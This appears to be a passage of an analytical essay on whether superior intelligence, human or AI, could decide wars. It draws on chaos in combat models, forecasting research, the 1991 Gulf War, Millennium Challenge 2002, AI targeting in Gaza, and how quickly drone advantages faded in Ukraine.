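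Vinyard's experiments were much larger. He first tested whether reversals occurred only when the starting forces varied. He varied nine pairs of parameters, one pair at a time, under 16 settings of the rest. Of the resulting 144 maps, 78 contained reversals. They appeared in every map that varied the starting forces or the delay before reinforcements arrived, and in none that varied the withdrawal thresholds. He then simulated about 4.5 billion battles, making different combinations of parameters random. Most of the random parameters varied by up to 5% either way, which Phalanx describes as well within the uncertainty of a real battlefield. Making the loss rates random reduced the average irregularity most, by a factor of about ten thousand, but one choice of random parameters increased it about a hundredfold.

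With randomness added, each point on the map gives the probability that Red wins, rather than a single winner as in the original. Commanders often need that probability. Suppose Blue's scouts report only that Red has between 300 and 500 troops, with every number equally likely. Nobody could be certain who will win, but since Red wins only if it has about 320 to 345 troops, Blue can expect to win about seven times in eight. A staff could act on those odds, and a planner that estimated them better than the enemy did would have a real advantage, even though it could not foresee the result of the next battle.

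Dewar and his colleagues cautioned, as Phalanx reports, that chaos in a combat model may or may not reflect chaos on the battlefield. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, complained that the Pentagon depended more and more on combat models that analysts had seldom verified or evaluated well, and called its approach "fatally flawed". The behavior of a model of this quality, whether chaotic or orderly, is weak evidence about whether war is chaotic. The RAND model does establish the narrower point that delays and thresholds, which every army has, can make results irregular without any bad luck.

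### A ceiling on what intelligence can do

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, questions the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in nearly every field. There may be little headroom because people already do a task almost perfectly, or because the task is too hard for anyone ever to do well. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes many predictions too hard, because even a superintelligence could predict a chaotic system only so far ahead. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Since planning relies on prediction, they conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic.

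Even in a chaotic system, the statistics are often still predictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But sometimes the statistics also change unpredictably. That would be a serious problem for a military planner, because the odds from one campaign might not hold in the next.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Computers have been better at chess than the best human since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times.

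Pinball is an awkward example because experts are extremely good at it, as readers of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the game's physics, pointed out. Experts catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that sends it back to them, and keep it away from the part of the table where its path is chaotic. The post describes this strategy too. One reader concluded that predicting a system and controlling it are different problems, and that speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another. For example, the controls of an experimental fusion reactor correct the hot gas inside so quickly that they don't need to forecast its behavior very far ahead.

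A commander can use the same method. If errors double daily, a headquarters that corrects its plan from fresh reports every two days lets them grow only fourfold between corrections. Elsewhere in the same investigation, AI Impacts accepts that one can control a chaotic system if corrections come faster than the errors grow. This is the strongest reply to the argument from chaos, and it favours quick decisions over deeply reasoned ones. But if a division takes ten days to move and the prediction horizon is 6.6 days, its commander has to commit it before he can know what it will face on arrival.

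An enemy makes control harder still. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argued that a clever intervention in a chaotic system may fail if other agents are also watching and correcting the system. Those agents would need to notice and react quickly, but they would not need to be as clever. The commenter added that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller can keep intervening.

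*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if unpredictability made planning impossible, it would rule out human planning too, yet people plan successfully all the time. To show that an AI system could do little better, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities there are to find. This objection seems fair against anyone who claims that chaos rules out a superior strategist, but it is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that the returns to intelligence diminish.

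### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied a similar argument to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, but see little evidence that it would gain much from long plans too intricate for people to follow. They compare a company led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by an AI system. The AI executive might pursue a strategy that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. They think the real world is too chaotic for such trees to be much use, because past a certain horizon even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb, which take only moderate skill to use.

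If they are right, an army would gain most from specialised tools under human command, and an AI strategist would add little. They stress that the people in such a contest would have AI too.

Their data come from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Heads of large companies averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2, while doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0. Yet the heads of large companies earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. AI Impacts suggests instead that executives also need qualities such as charisma, and that companies may have to accept a little less intelligence to get them. The figures also show who gets these jobs, not how much intelligence helps people do them well. And the differences between Swedish professions are tiny compared with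 the gap that believers in superintelligence have in mind.

AI Impacts also argues that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them takes skill, so the most intelligent player may keep an edge even beyond the horizon. It thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong to conclude that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. In its view, they have shown that the skill gap may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. This matters in war because a small edge can add up over many engagements.

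A similar dispute concerns manipulation. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain may make some behaviour unpredictable, and people therefore harder to manipulate. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation anyway, and mention how hard it is to persuade a dog to give up a bone. But con artists manipulate people successfully without being able to simulate a brain.

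### How predictable political events have been

Theory can't tell us how much better it is possible to forecast than the best humans do, but forecasting tournaments give some idea. In these tournaments, large numbers of people put probabilities on definite events, such as whether a government will fall by a given date, and their answers are scored afterwards. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such forecasts from political and economic experts in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple statistical rules did better than the average expert. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

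The apparent prediction horizon turned out to depend on the forecaster. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues took part in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with questions that mostly closed within a year. A small group of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, did much better than the rest. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that this group was more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. Better judgement, without secret information, had roughly tripled the useful range. The ordinary forecasters therefore can't have been close to the limit set by chaos, though this doesn't show how much further ahead a better mind could predict.

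AI systems have been catching up with the superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models about events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model at 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. If the trend up to that point continued, the best models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

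A model that matched skilled human forecasters would give a government an ability it can already get by hiring them. To support the idea of an AI strategist, models would have to forecast much better than those people on questions about war. Forecasting tournaments also leave out the enemy's reply. Predicting a ceasefire in a tournament does not change its odds, but a general who attacks because he expects a weak defence may give his enemy a reason to strengthen it. Even a well-calibrated forecast would then be out of date by the time his troops arrived.

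## The 1991 Gulf War: a one-sided victory with friction intact

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and by the following January a coalition led by the United States had gathered about 795,000 troops to drive it out. Analysts expected the Coalition to win, but every published forecast of its casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten, according to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996). People who think a big enough lead can decide a war usually cite this one because the margin of victory was so large.

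### A hundred hours on the ground

The air campaign began on 17 January 1991 and went on for more than five weeks before the ground attack of 24 February. Iraq had 43 divisions in the area, with conscripts at the border and the elite Republican Guard well to the rear. While Marines openly practised landings off the Kuwaiti coast, two army corps moved secretly hundreds of miles to the west. They then swung round the Iraqi flank in the "left hook", while other Marines broke straight through the Iraqi line towards Kuwait City. The ground war stopped after 100 hours.

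Biddle puts the number of attackers killed at 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in winning the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high. The American VII Corps, which fought the Republican Guard, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles of any kind to enemy fire. Estimates of the Iraqi dead differ widely. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives a figure of 20,000 to 50,000, but the political scientist John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), thinks probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died.

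Aschenbrenner uses the war to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters. He lists guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He writes that these advantages were "utterly and completely decisive", though not "godlike", and he thinks a short lead in superintelligence could be as decisive. To support this, he says the Coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. Biddle finds instead that the Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, although the Iraqis had the local advantage in numbers in several of the main battles.

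The Coalition also fought with weapons that it had already built, delivered and trained with for years. A one-year lead in AI would be a lead in research until factories had produced the new weapons and troops had trained with them. Ordinary staff officers planned the 1991 campaign, so it is a precedent for better technology but gives little evidence about better strategists.

### Friction on the winning side

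Barry Watts, who had led part of the US Air Force's survey of the air campaign, searched the war for the difficulties that Clausewitz described. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996), he reported finding them at every level, including on the winning side.

Coalition planners had five months to plan the first two days of bombing in fine detail. They had to plan the third day while the war was going on, and airmen came to call it the "day from hell". Low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth bombers on the second and third nights. To avoid Iraqi guns and missiles, commanders then moved low-flying aircraft up to medium altitude, from which unguided bombs could easily miss by 200 feet. The officer in charge of air planning came to regard the weather as his biggest problem.

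Better weather would not have helped with Iraq's nuclear programme, because the Coalition did not understand what it was trying to bomb. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq gave up on large reactors, which bombers could find, and turned to enriching uranium by three methods at scattered, disguised sites. At the end of the war, American intelligence had eight nuclear targets on its list, but international inspectors later found 39 facilities at 19 locations. Coalition crews could hit almost anything they could identify, but Iraq had adapted over ten years by making its nuclear sites hard to identify.

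The escape of much of the Republican Guard is the most instructive of Watts's cases, because the Coalition's own success helped cause it. The plan required the Marines to hold the Iraqis in Kuwait for seven to ten days while the main attack, the "left hook", came round behind them. After a battle in late January showed that the Iraqis fought worse than expected, the Marines replanned their advance to reach Kuwait City in three days, but the main attack was still due to start a day after theirs. General Schwarzkopf, the Coalition commander, brought it forward by many hours when he heard that the Iraqis were preparing to leave. VII Corps still halted for the first night, and the Iraqis began a general withdrawal the next night. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were. On 1 March about 840 Iraqi tanks were outside Coalition control, including at least 365 of the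 Guard's modern T-72s.

Some critics blamed the enemy's escape on the army's insistence on keeping its units in step. James Burton, a retired air force colonel, made this argument in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pushing Them Out Back Door* (1993), quoting the strategist John Boyd's warning that synchronised units move at the pace of the slowest. Army officers who had fought in the war replied angrily. Watts sides largely with Burton. Advancing in line reduces friction inside one's own force, since units are less likely to get lost or fire on each other, but here it gave the enemy time to leave.

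### The difference in friction

Watts argues that the Coalition won despite all this trouble because the Iraqis had far more. He thinks that armies will never get rid of friction, and that new technology matters mainly when it shifts the balance of friction between the two sides.

Watts admits that nobody has a scale for measuring that balance, but he proposes two rough indicators. One is decision-cycle time, or how quickly each side acts and responds. He compares the Iraqis to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's and sees the opponent's pieces only when they attack. Scale AI makes almost the same chess comparison, but Watts counts only moves that troops carried out on the ground.

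The other indicator is which viable options each side still has. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, hoped to draw the Coalition into a bloody ground battle before bombing wore his army down, and so turn American opinion against the war. When he tried this at the end of January, he assumed that his troops could move at night. A radar aircraft spotted at least two brigades on the road, and air attacks stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. His air force had planned to sit out the war in hardened shelters, but guided bombs began to break the shelters open and its aircraft started fleeing to Iran. By the end of February, his best remaining option was to get as many men and tanks out as he could.

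Watts applies both indicators to the German conquest of France in 1940 and concludes that the imbalance then was about as large as in 1991. The Germans also fell short in a similar way, letting some 338,000 Allied troops escape from Dunkirk. Half a century of technology had apparently not changed the pattern much, although two campaigns that he picked for their similarity can't establish a trend. Watts also doesn't discuss that an army losing for any reason will react late and run out of options, so the indicators may reflect a defeat without explaining it.

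By this standard, an AI strategist would only have to keep its own side's friction below the enemy's. But much of the imbalance in 1991 came from bombing Iraqi headquarters, aircraft and roads, which a planner could not have done without an air force.

### Biddle: technology that punished mistakes

Biddle doubts that the left hook explains the low losses, though many people credited it. VII Corps ended up attacking the Republican Guard head-on, from the direction the Guard expected, and the Marines went straight through the strongest defences on the border, yet neither suffered heavily. Better equipment alone does not explain the low losses either, since the Marines fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the army did. The Iraqis had not all given up, as at least 600 of their tanks were in divisions that fought back.

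He attributes the one-sided victory to Iraqi mistakes that advanced weapons allowed the Americans to exploit. He closely examines the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February and named after a map line. In a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles ran into a Republican Guard brigade and destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. The Guard's lookouts sent no warning. Many crews, used to weeks of bombing, mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran from their tanks to the shelters.

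Researchers reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation so they could rerun it with the mistakes corrected or the technology removed. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None (both Iraqi errors, full American technology) | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
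| Iraqis get warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Both errors, Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, Americans without thermal sights or command of the air | 40 |
| Both errors, Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

The effects are nonlinear. Correcting either Iraqi error alone saves almost no Iraqi tanks, but correcting both turns a massacre into a fight with heavy losses for the attackers. Thermal sights can see through a sandstorm but not through earth, so they can't find a tank hidden below ground level. The tank rises to fire only when its own crew sees a target, which means the fight takes place at short range, where better sights matter much less. If the Iraqis also have warning, every crew is in its tank by then. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little in wars between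 equally skilled ones.

The table understates how much the Iraqis would have had to improve. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle explains that the simulation gives them American standards of skill in everything except the two errors. The row with almost 50 losses therefore describes American-quality soldiers using Iraqi equipment. The real Guard also shot badly and could not coordinate its artillery, so to match that result it would have had to improve far more than its digging.

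That paper answers several critics. Daryl Press thought that either skill or technology alone was enough. He pointed to Marines with older weapons who beat off an Iraqi attack at the Burqan oil field without loss, and to a battle at Wadi al Batin where American tanks won at short range. Biddle replies that defending is easier than attacking, and that the 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al Batin scored at most 11 hits but still knocked out four American ones. Watts and Thomas Mahnken objected that Biddle had generalised from one brief battle, and preferred to explain the result by "situation awareness", a better grasp of what was happening. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Press (2001) later took the opposite view in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, calling air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" and stressing the training and equipment of the ground troops.

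Press and Biddle disagree partly because Press is explaining why the Coalition won so easily, while Biddle is explaining why it lost so few people. Press is probably right that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed to win. Biddle explains the low casualties better, though his account relies heavily on one simulated battle.

His account also implies a limit on what an AI strategist could have done for Iraq. Iraq needed soldiers who dug in tanks and posted lookouts without being told, which takes years of training. Every Western army teaches these measures, so Saddam's generals did not need a superhuman mind to think of them.

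### Millennium Challenge 2002

Eleven years after the war, the US military tested its ideas about information superiority against a more resourceful opponent. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a wargame with about 13,500 participants that combined live troops and computer simulation. Blue, the American side, had superior sensors, communications and databases. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed country on the Persian Gulf.

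Blue expected to destroy Red's communication lines and then listen to its satellite phones. Van Riper sent his orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals. When Blue delivered an ultimatum, he assumed an attack would follow and struck first, with a mass of missiles and swarms of small boats. In the computer simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, perhaps 20,000 Americans would have been on board.

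The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. According to Micah Zenko's 2015 reconstruction in *War on the Rocks*, they then ordered Red to expose its air-defence radars and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander when he found that others were overruling his orders, and Blue won. He complained that the exercise had become a script for approving ideas it was supposed to test. Senior officers denied any rigging, arguing that the live troops were available only briefly and that ending on the first day would have wasted the rest of their time. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later conceded in its final report that the restrictions on Red had eventually scripted the result.

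Nobody disputes the surprise attack or the reset, but people still argue about whether the simulation treated the boats and the ships' defences realistically, so the figure of 16 ships is not very reliable. Because the organisers restricted Van Riper, nobody found out whether Blue would have adapted to his methods in the second round.

Those who believe superior intelligence can decide wars can reasonably cite this case. Van Riper out-thought a much better equipped opponent by working out what Blue expected. But he was a human with a small staff, and his best ideas were to use couriers and lamps. Blue's sensors and databases, the sources most military AI relies on, gave it little protection from an enemy who avoided producing the signals they were built to collect.

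### What the victory did not settle

The Coalition achieved its central aim of freeing Kuwait, so by the standard used here the victory was decisive on that point. It was less successful in its other political aims. Saddam stayed in power and used surviving troops to crush uprisings in the south and north within weeks. In October 1994, as Watts records, Iraq again massed up to 70,000 soldiers near Kuwait, including two Republican Guard divisions, and the United States had to rush forces back. Mueller estimates that the loss of Iraqi lives and the suffering after the war far exceeded those of the fighting itself.

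As Watts grants, inspectors did end the nuclear programme, under terms that Iraq accepted because it had lost the war. Battlefield success gave the Coalition a bargaining position, and the political result depended on how it used that position over the next twelve years. By 2003 American intelligence had made the opposite mistake from 1991, believing in weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. The invasion that followed removed Saddam within a month and led to years of insurgency.

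The worst misjudgements of 1990 and 1991 also came before the ground war. Kuwait's rulers had seen secret American photographs of the Iraqi build-up, but the day before the invasion they still thought Saddam was bluffing. Saddam expected a war of attrition like the one he had fought against Iran. A good adviser, human or artificial, might have corrected either belief. Watts is pessimistic about this because studies of surprise attacks from Pearl Harbor onwards find that warnings were usually available, but leaders interpreted them according to what they already expected. Greater intelligence would help an adviser interpret the warnings, but the leader would still have to accept that interpretation.

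In "Is Strategy an Illusion?" (*International Security*, 2000), the political scientist Richard Betts examines ten reasons for thinking that nobody can make strategy work. Some are about knowledge, for instance that results depend on luck and that complex events do not follow plans. Others are about leaders, who misread their enemies and themselves, and about armies and governments, which weaken a plan through friction, routine and compromise. Strategists who succeed also look wiser in hindsight. Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 looks like genius now, but the odds were poor at the time.

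Betts argues that strategy is possible, but harder and riskier than its practitioners like to believe. He does not think war is always chaotic, and points out that if it were, no advice about it would be worth giving, including advice to stay out. He recommends simple plans with few steps between the fighting and the political goal, generous margins for error, and force only where the stakes justify the risk of failure.

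Simple arithmetic shows why plans with fewer links are preferable. If a plan needs five independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, it works about 59% of the time. A brilliant strategist who raises every step to 95% increases that to 77%, while an ordinary one who finds a plan with only two steps, each still at 90%, gets 81%. If Betts is right, a superior mind would add most by finding a short plan or recognizing that there isn't one. In 1991 nobody had a short plan for changing Iraq, although there was one for freeing Kuwait.

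### Faster targeting in Gaza

Since 2023, the best-documented case of AI tools speeding up target selection in a military campaign has been Israel's war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the short war of May 2021, he said, a system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked about half of them. On those figures, the daily rate rose about 700-fold. The system, called the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites as targets.

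After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army used such tools on a much larger scale. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined every target independently.

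Both systems only sort data about people and places. They do not advise on whether to fight, what to demand or when to stop. Israel's government had set out to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to bring back the hostages. When the ceasefire took effect two years later, in October 2025, Hamas was weaker but still armed, and most of the hostages who came home alive had been released in negotiated exchanges. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted more than 67,000 dead, and Israel had lost support abroad because of the destruction.

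No public evidence shows whether the speed of targeting helped or hindered this political result. Ground troops, the blockade, the defeats of Hamas's allies and pressure from Washington all affected the outcome, and the software's effect cannot be separated from theirs. Judging by Kochavi's own numbers, the limit seems to have moved from finding targets to attacking them. If the army could attack only half of the targets the machine proposed in 2021, a faster machine would mostly have added targets that the army could not attack.

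## Drones and jamming in Ukraine: how fast an advantage wears off

In 1991, Iraq's army had six weeks between the first bombs and the ceasefire, too little time to learn to counter American sensors and guided weapons. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war since February 2022, and each has had time to counter most of what the other tried. The record is clearest for small drones and the jammers that stop them, because new versions came out quickly and researchers noted roughly when each appeared.

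Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the chronology in *Mapping the MilTech War*, written for the French research institute Ifri and based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. By their account, drones caused fewer than 10% of casualties at the front in 2022 and more than 70% in 2025.

### From radio to glass fibre

In spring 2022, Ukrainian units began using the Mavic, a small commercial drone from the Chinese company DJI, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. A pilot steers the drone by radio, and a jammer transmits noise on the same frequency until the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's signal. Russia brought up large jammers on trucks, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries.

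FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies straight into the target, arrived early in 2023 and changed the problem for both armies. Over that year jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kg. Listening units worked out which frequencies the drones used so that jammers could concentrate on them, and pilots responded by changing frequency. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control software that warns the pilot of jamming and switches channels automatically. Russian jammers were good at drowning out a wide band of frequencies but poor at imitating the control signals, and Ukraine's small drones kept flying.

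Frequency changes are a large part of why people say an advantage in Ukraine lasts only weeks. David Axe, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, collected two estimates from summer 2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it was usually a few months but sometimes a few weeks, for instance when the Russians experimented with frequencies. Both men follow the war closely, but these are their judgements, and neither timed a sample of innovations. Some of the faster figures measure how quickly Ukraine can make a new device, which is little guide to how long the device stays useful. Phachulia (2026), for example, writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that Ukraine has compressed development from years into weeks or even days.

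Fibre-optic control removed the radio link. The drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands to it and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) credits Russia with using the idea first. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukrainians had experimented with it since 2022 but struggled to make enough, while Russia saw the technology and stepped up production from November 2024. By mid-2025 Ukraine was catching up, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs of its own, according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank.

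Russia's lead therefore lasted about eight months, but the protection against jamming has lasted much longer. Vivdych reported in September 2026, in *20% to 70%*, that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Troops can shoot at them or put up physical barriers, but no electronic countermeasure has made them obsolete. A good invention may keep working for years after the enemy has copied it, but by then it no longer favours either side.

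Onboard target recognition is another way to get around jamming. Software follows the target in the camera image, so the drone can finish its attack even if the radio link fails near the end. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles in 2024, and that drones able to find targets automatically appeared in 2025. Nobody seems to have measured how long this advantage lasts. The advantage comes from narrow systems, and a human operator still usually decides whether to attack.

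### Interceptors and jets

Away from the front, Ukraine had to stop the Shahed, a cheap long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia began launching in autumn 2022. Patriot missiles could shoot it down but were too expensive for the job. In AP's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot compares a missile costing about $2 million with his interceptor drone, which costs about $2,200 and can land and be reused if it misses. Front-line crews had improvised the first interceptors. In April 2024 the state agency Brave1 opened a competition for purpose-built ones that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security.

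With improved defences, including these interceptors, Ukraine came to stop around 90% of Shaheds. Russia then switched to jet engines. The new drones fly at 240 to 500 km/h, compared with less than 200 km/h for an ordinary Shahed. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* cites Ukrainian military data showing that Russia launched about 450 of the new drones in June 2026 and 2,850 in August. In September the deputy commander of a Ukrainian army corps complained that "we don't even know what to do about them".

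Ten weeks later the Ukrainians were doing much better. Muchitsch (2026) writes in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that nearly half of the jet-powered drones escaped interception at the start of the summer. In the last full week of November, Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126, or 77.4%, compared with 91% of other types, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The General Staff said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones* that fighter aircraft made many of the interceptions, so part of the recovery came from old weapons. These are one side's figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

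If the figures are roughly right, the jets lost most of their advantage over other drones in six months. Their escape rate was 30 to 40 percentage points higher at the start of the summer and about 14 points higher in that late November week, when 9% of other drones escaped. But the number of jets getting through rose, because Russia more than made up for the lost advantage with production. Nearly half of the 450 jets launched in June escaped, or about 200 in the month, and 255 escaped in that single week of November.

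| Advantage | How long it lasted | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian scouting drones, from spring 2022 | A few months, until Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers | Dates given by Kostiuk and colleagues |
| New drones and new defences, including frequency changes | Two weeks to three months | Bendett's estimate, in CEPA |
| Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones, from November 2024 | About eight months | Dates given by Kostiuk and colleagues and the Atlantic Council |
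| Fibre's protection against jamming | About two years so far | Use reported by Vivdych |
| Onboard target recognition, from 2024 | Unknown | No published measurement |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones, in large numbers from 2025 | About a year, until the jets came | Dates given by Reuters |
| Russian jet drones, from summer 2026 | Mostly gone in six months | Interception rates from Ukraine's General Staff |

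The popular claim that an advantage lasts weeks fits cases where the enemy could respond with changes a technician can make on a laptop. When the response required a new airframe or factory line, the advantage lasted most of a year.

### Luttwak's paradox

In a 2002 talk on his book, the strategist Edward Luttwak offered a general explanation for why advantages fade. A firm with a good product does better by selling more of it, he said, but a side that keeps repeating a winning formula in war will eventually fail, "because your very victory evokes reactions". *Strategy* (Luttwak 2002) gives the example of a truly unbeatable antitank weapon, which would soon have no targets because armies would stop using tanks. Luttwak calls this the paradoxical logic of strategy, in which the methods that work best give the enemy the strongest reason to counter them. Russia, for example, switched to jet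 engines in response to Ukraine's success in shooting down its propeller drones.

In a review of the book *The Logic of War and Peace*, Hood (2020), an Australian air force engineer, argues that brilliant equipment attracts countermeasures, so less remarkable equipment often stays modestly useful for longer. Fighter aircraft firing cannon at jet drones are a fair example.

The logic depends on an enemy who can react. Luttwak describes surprise as a moment when the enemy is not reacting at all, which suspends the ordinary difficulties of conflict. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, a set of notes on his book, also quotes him allowing that other things can sometimes outweigh the logic. An enemy may not have time to react, as Iraq's army did not in 1991. It may also lack the industry. Ukraine knows how to stop a ballistic missile, but it depends on its allies for the advanced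 interceptors and never has enough of them, so Russia's advantage in these missiles has persisted while others faded. Or the enemy may not know that it needs to react. Germany kept using its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War because its commanders did not realise that the British were reading the messages.

A brief advantage can still produce lasting gains. In autumn 2025, according to Axe, Russian armoured vehicles moved under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on Ukrainian drones. Ukraine fitted many drones with thermal cameras, and Russian gains fell from a peak of about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the month. The weather and heavy Russian losses may also have contributed. By then, though, Russian vehicles had broken through around the city of Pokrovsk and hastened the collapse of its defences, and Ukraine did not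 win the city back with its better cameras.

Ukraine gained an even more durable advantage at sea, because Russia could not replace a cruiser as quickly as a workshop could build drones. Kostiuk and colleagues cite estimates that Ukraine's explosive drone boats, together with missiles and aircraft, disabled or destroyed about a third of the Russian Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved its main warships away from Crimea, and Ukraine reopened some of its grain export routes, though Russia has since improved its harbour defences.

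Luttwak's theory partly supports and partly weakens the argument about AI strategists. He remarks that Hitler's army won almost every battle, but that tactical and operational skill could not make up for choosing to fight Russia and America with Italy and Bulgaria as allies. An AI system that only improved the fighting could not have made up for that choice either. But Luttwak also thinks that stopping before success turns into overreach takes "enormous, cold, calculating intellect", because everyone around a victorious leader is applauding. A good AI strategist might supply that intellect, if the leader listened.

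### A model of a fading advantage

A simple model illustrates how the speed of invention and the speed of the enemy's reply combine. It is not an estimate for the war in Ukraine.

Suppose that each innovation gives one side an advantage *a*, such as an extra ten percentage points of drones getting through. The advantage fades exponentially, so that after *t* weeks it is *a*e^(−*t*/τ). The time constant τ is how long it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size. Added up over its whole life, one innovation is worth *a*τ. If a new one of the same size arrives every *T* weeks, the average advantage is:

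average advantage = *a*τ/*T*

When τ and *T* are both eight weeks, the average advantage is *a*. It rises to about 1.6*a* with each innovation and falls to about 0.6*a* just before the next. If the side innovates every four weeks instead, the average doubles to 2*a*. If the enemy also responds twice as fast, τ falls to four weeks and the average returns to *a*, even though the side is innovating twice as often as before.

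A side can raise its average advantage by introducing innovations that last longer, as well as by innovating faster. An innovation with a time constant of 104 weeks, introduced once every two years, gives the same average advantage as an equally large one with a time constant of eight weeks, introduced every eight weeks. A planner who could tell which inventions the enemy would find hard to counter might gain more than one who produced many that were easy to counter. Fibre-optic control was a long-lasting invention, but it benefited only one side until Ukraine could make its own in large numbers.

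The model leaves out the enemy's own innovations, which would have to be subtracted from a side's advantage. If both sides invented and replied at the same rate, neither would have an advantage on average, however fast they went. The model also treats every innovation as the same size and assumes that an advantage has no lasting effects once it disappears, which was untrue at Pokrovsk and in the Black Sea.

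### Can the faster learner stay ahead?

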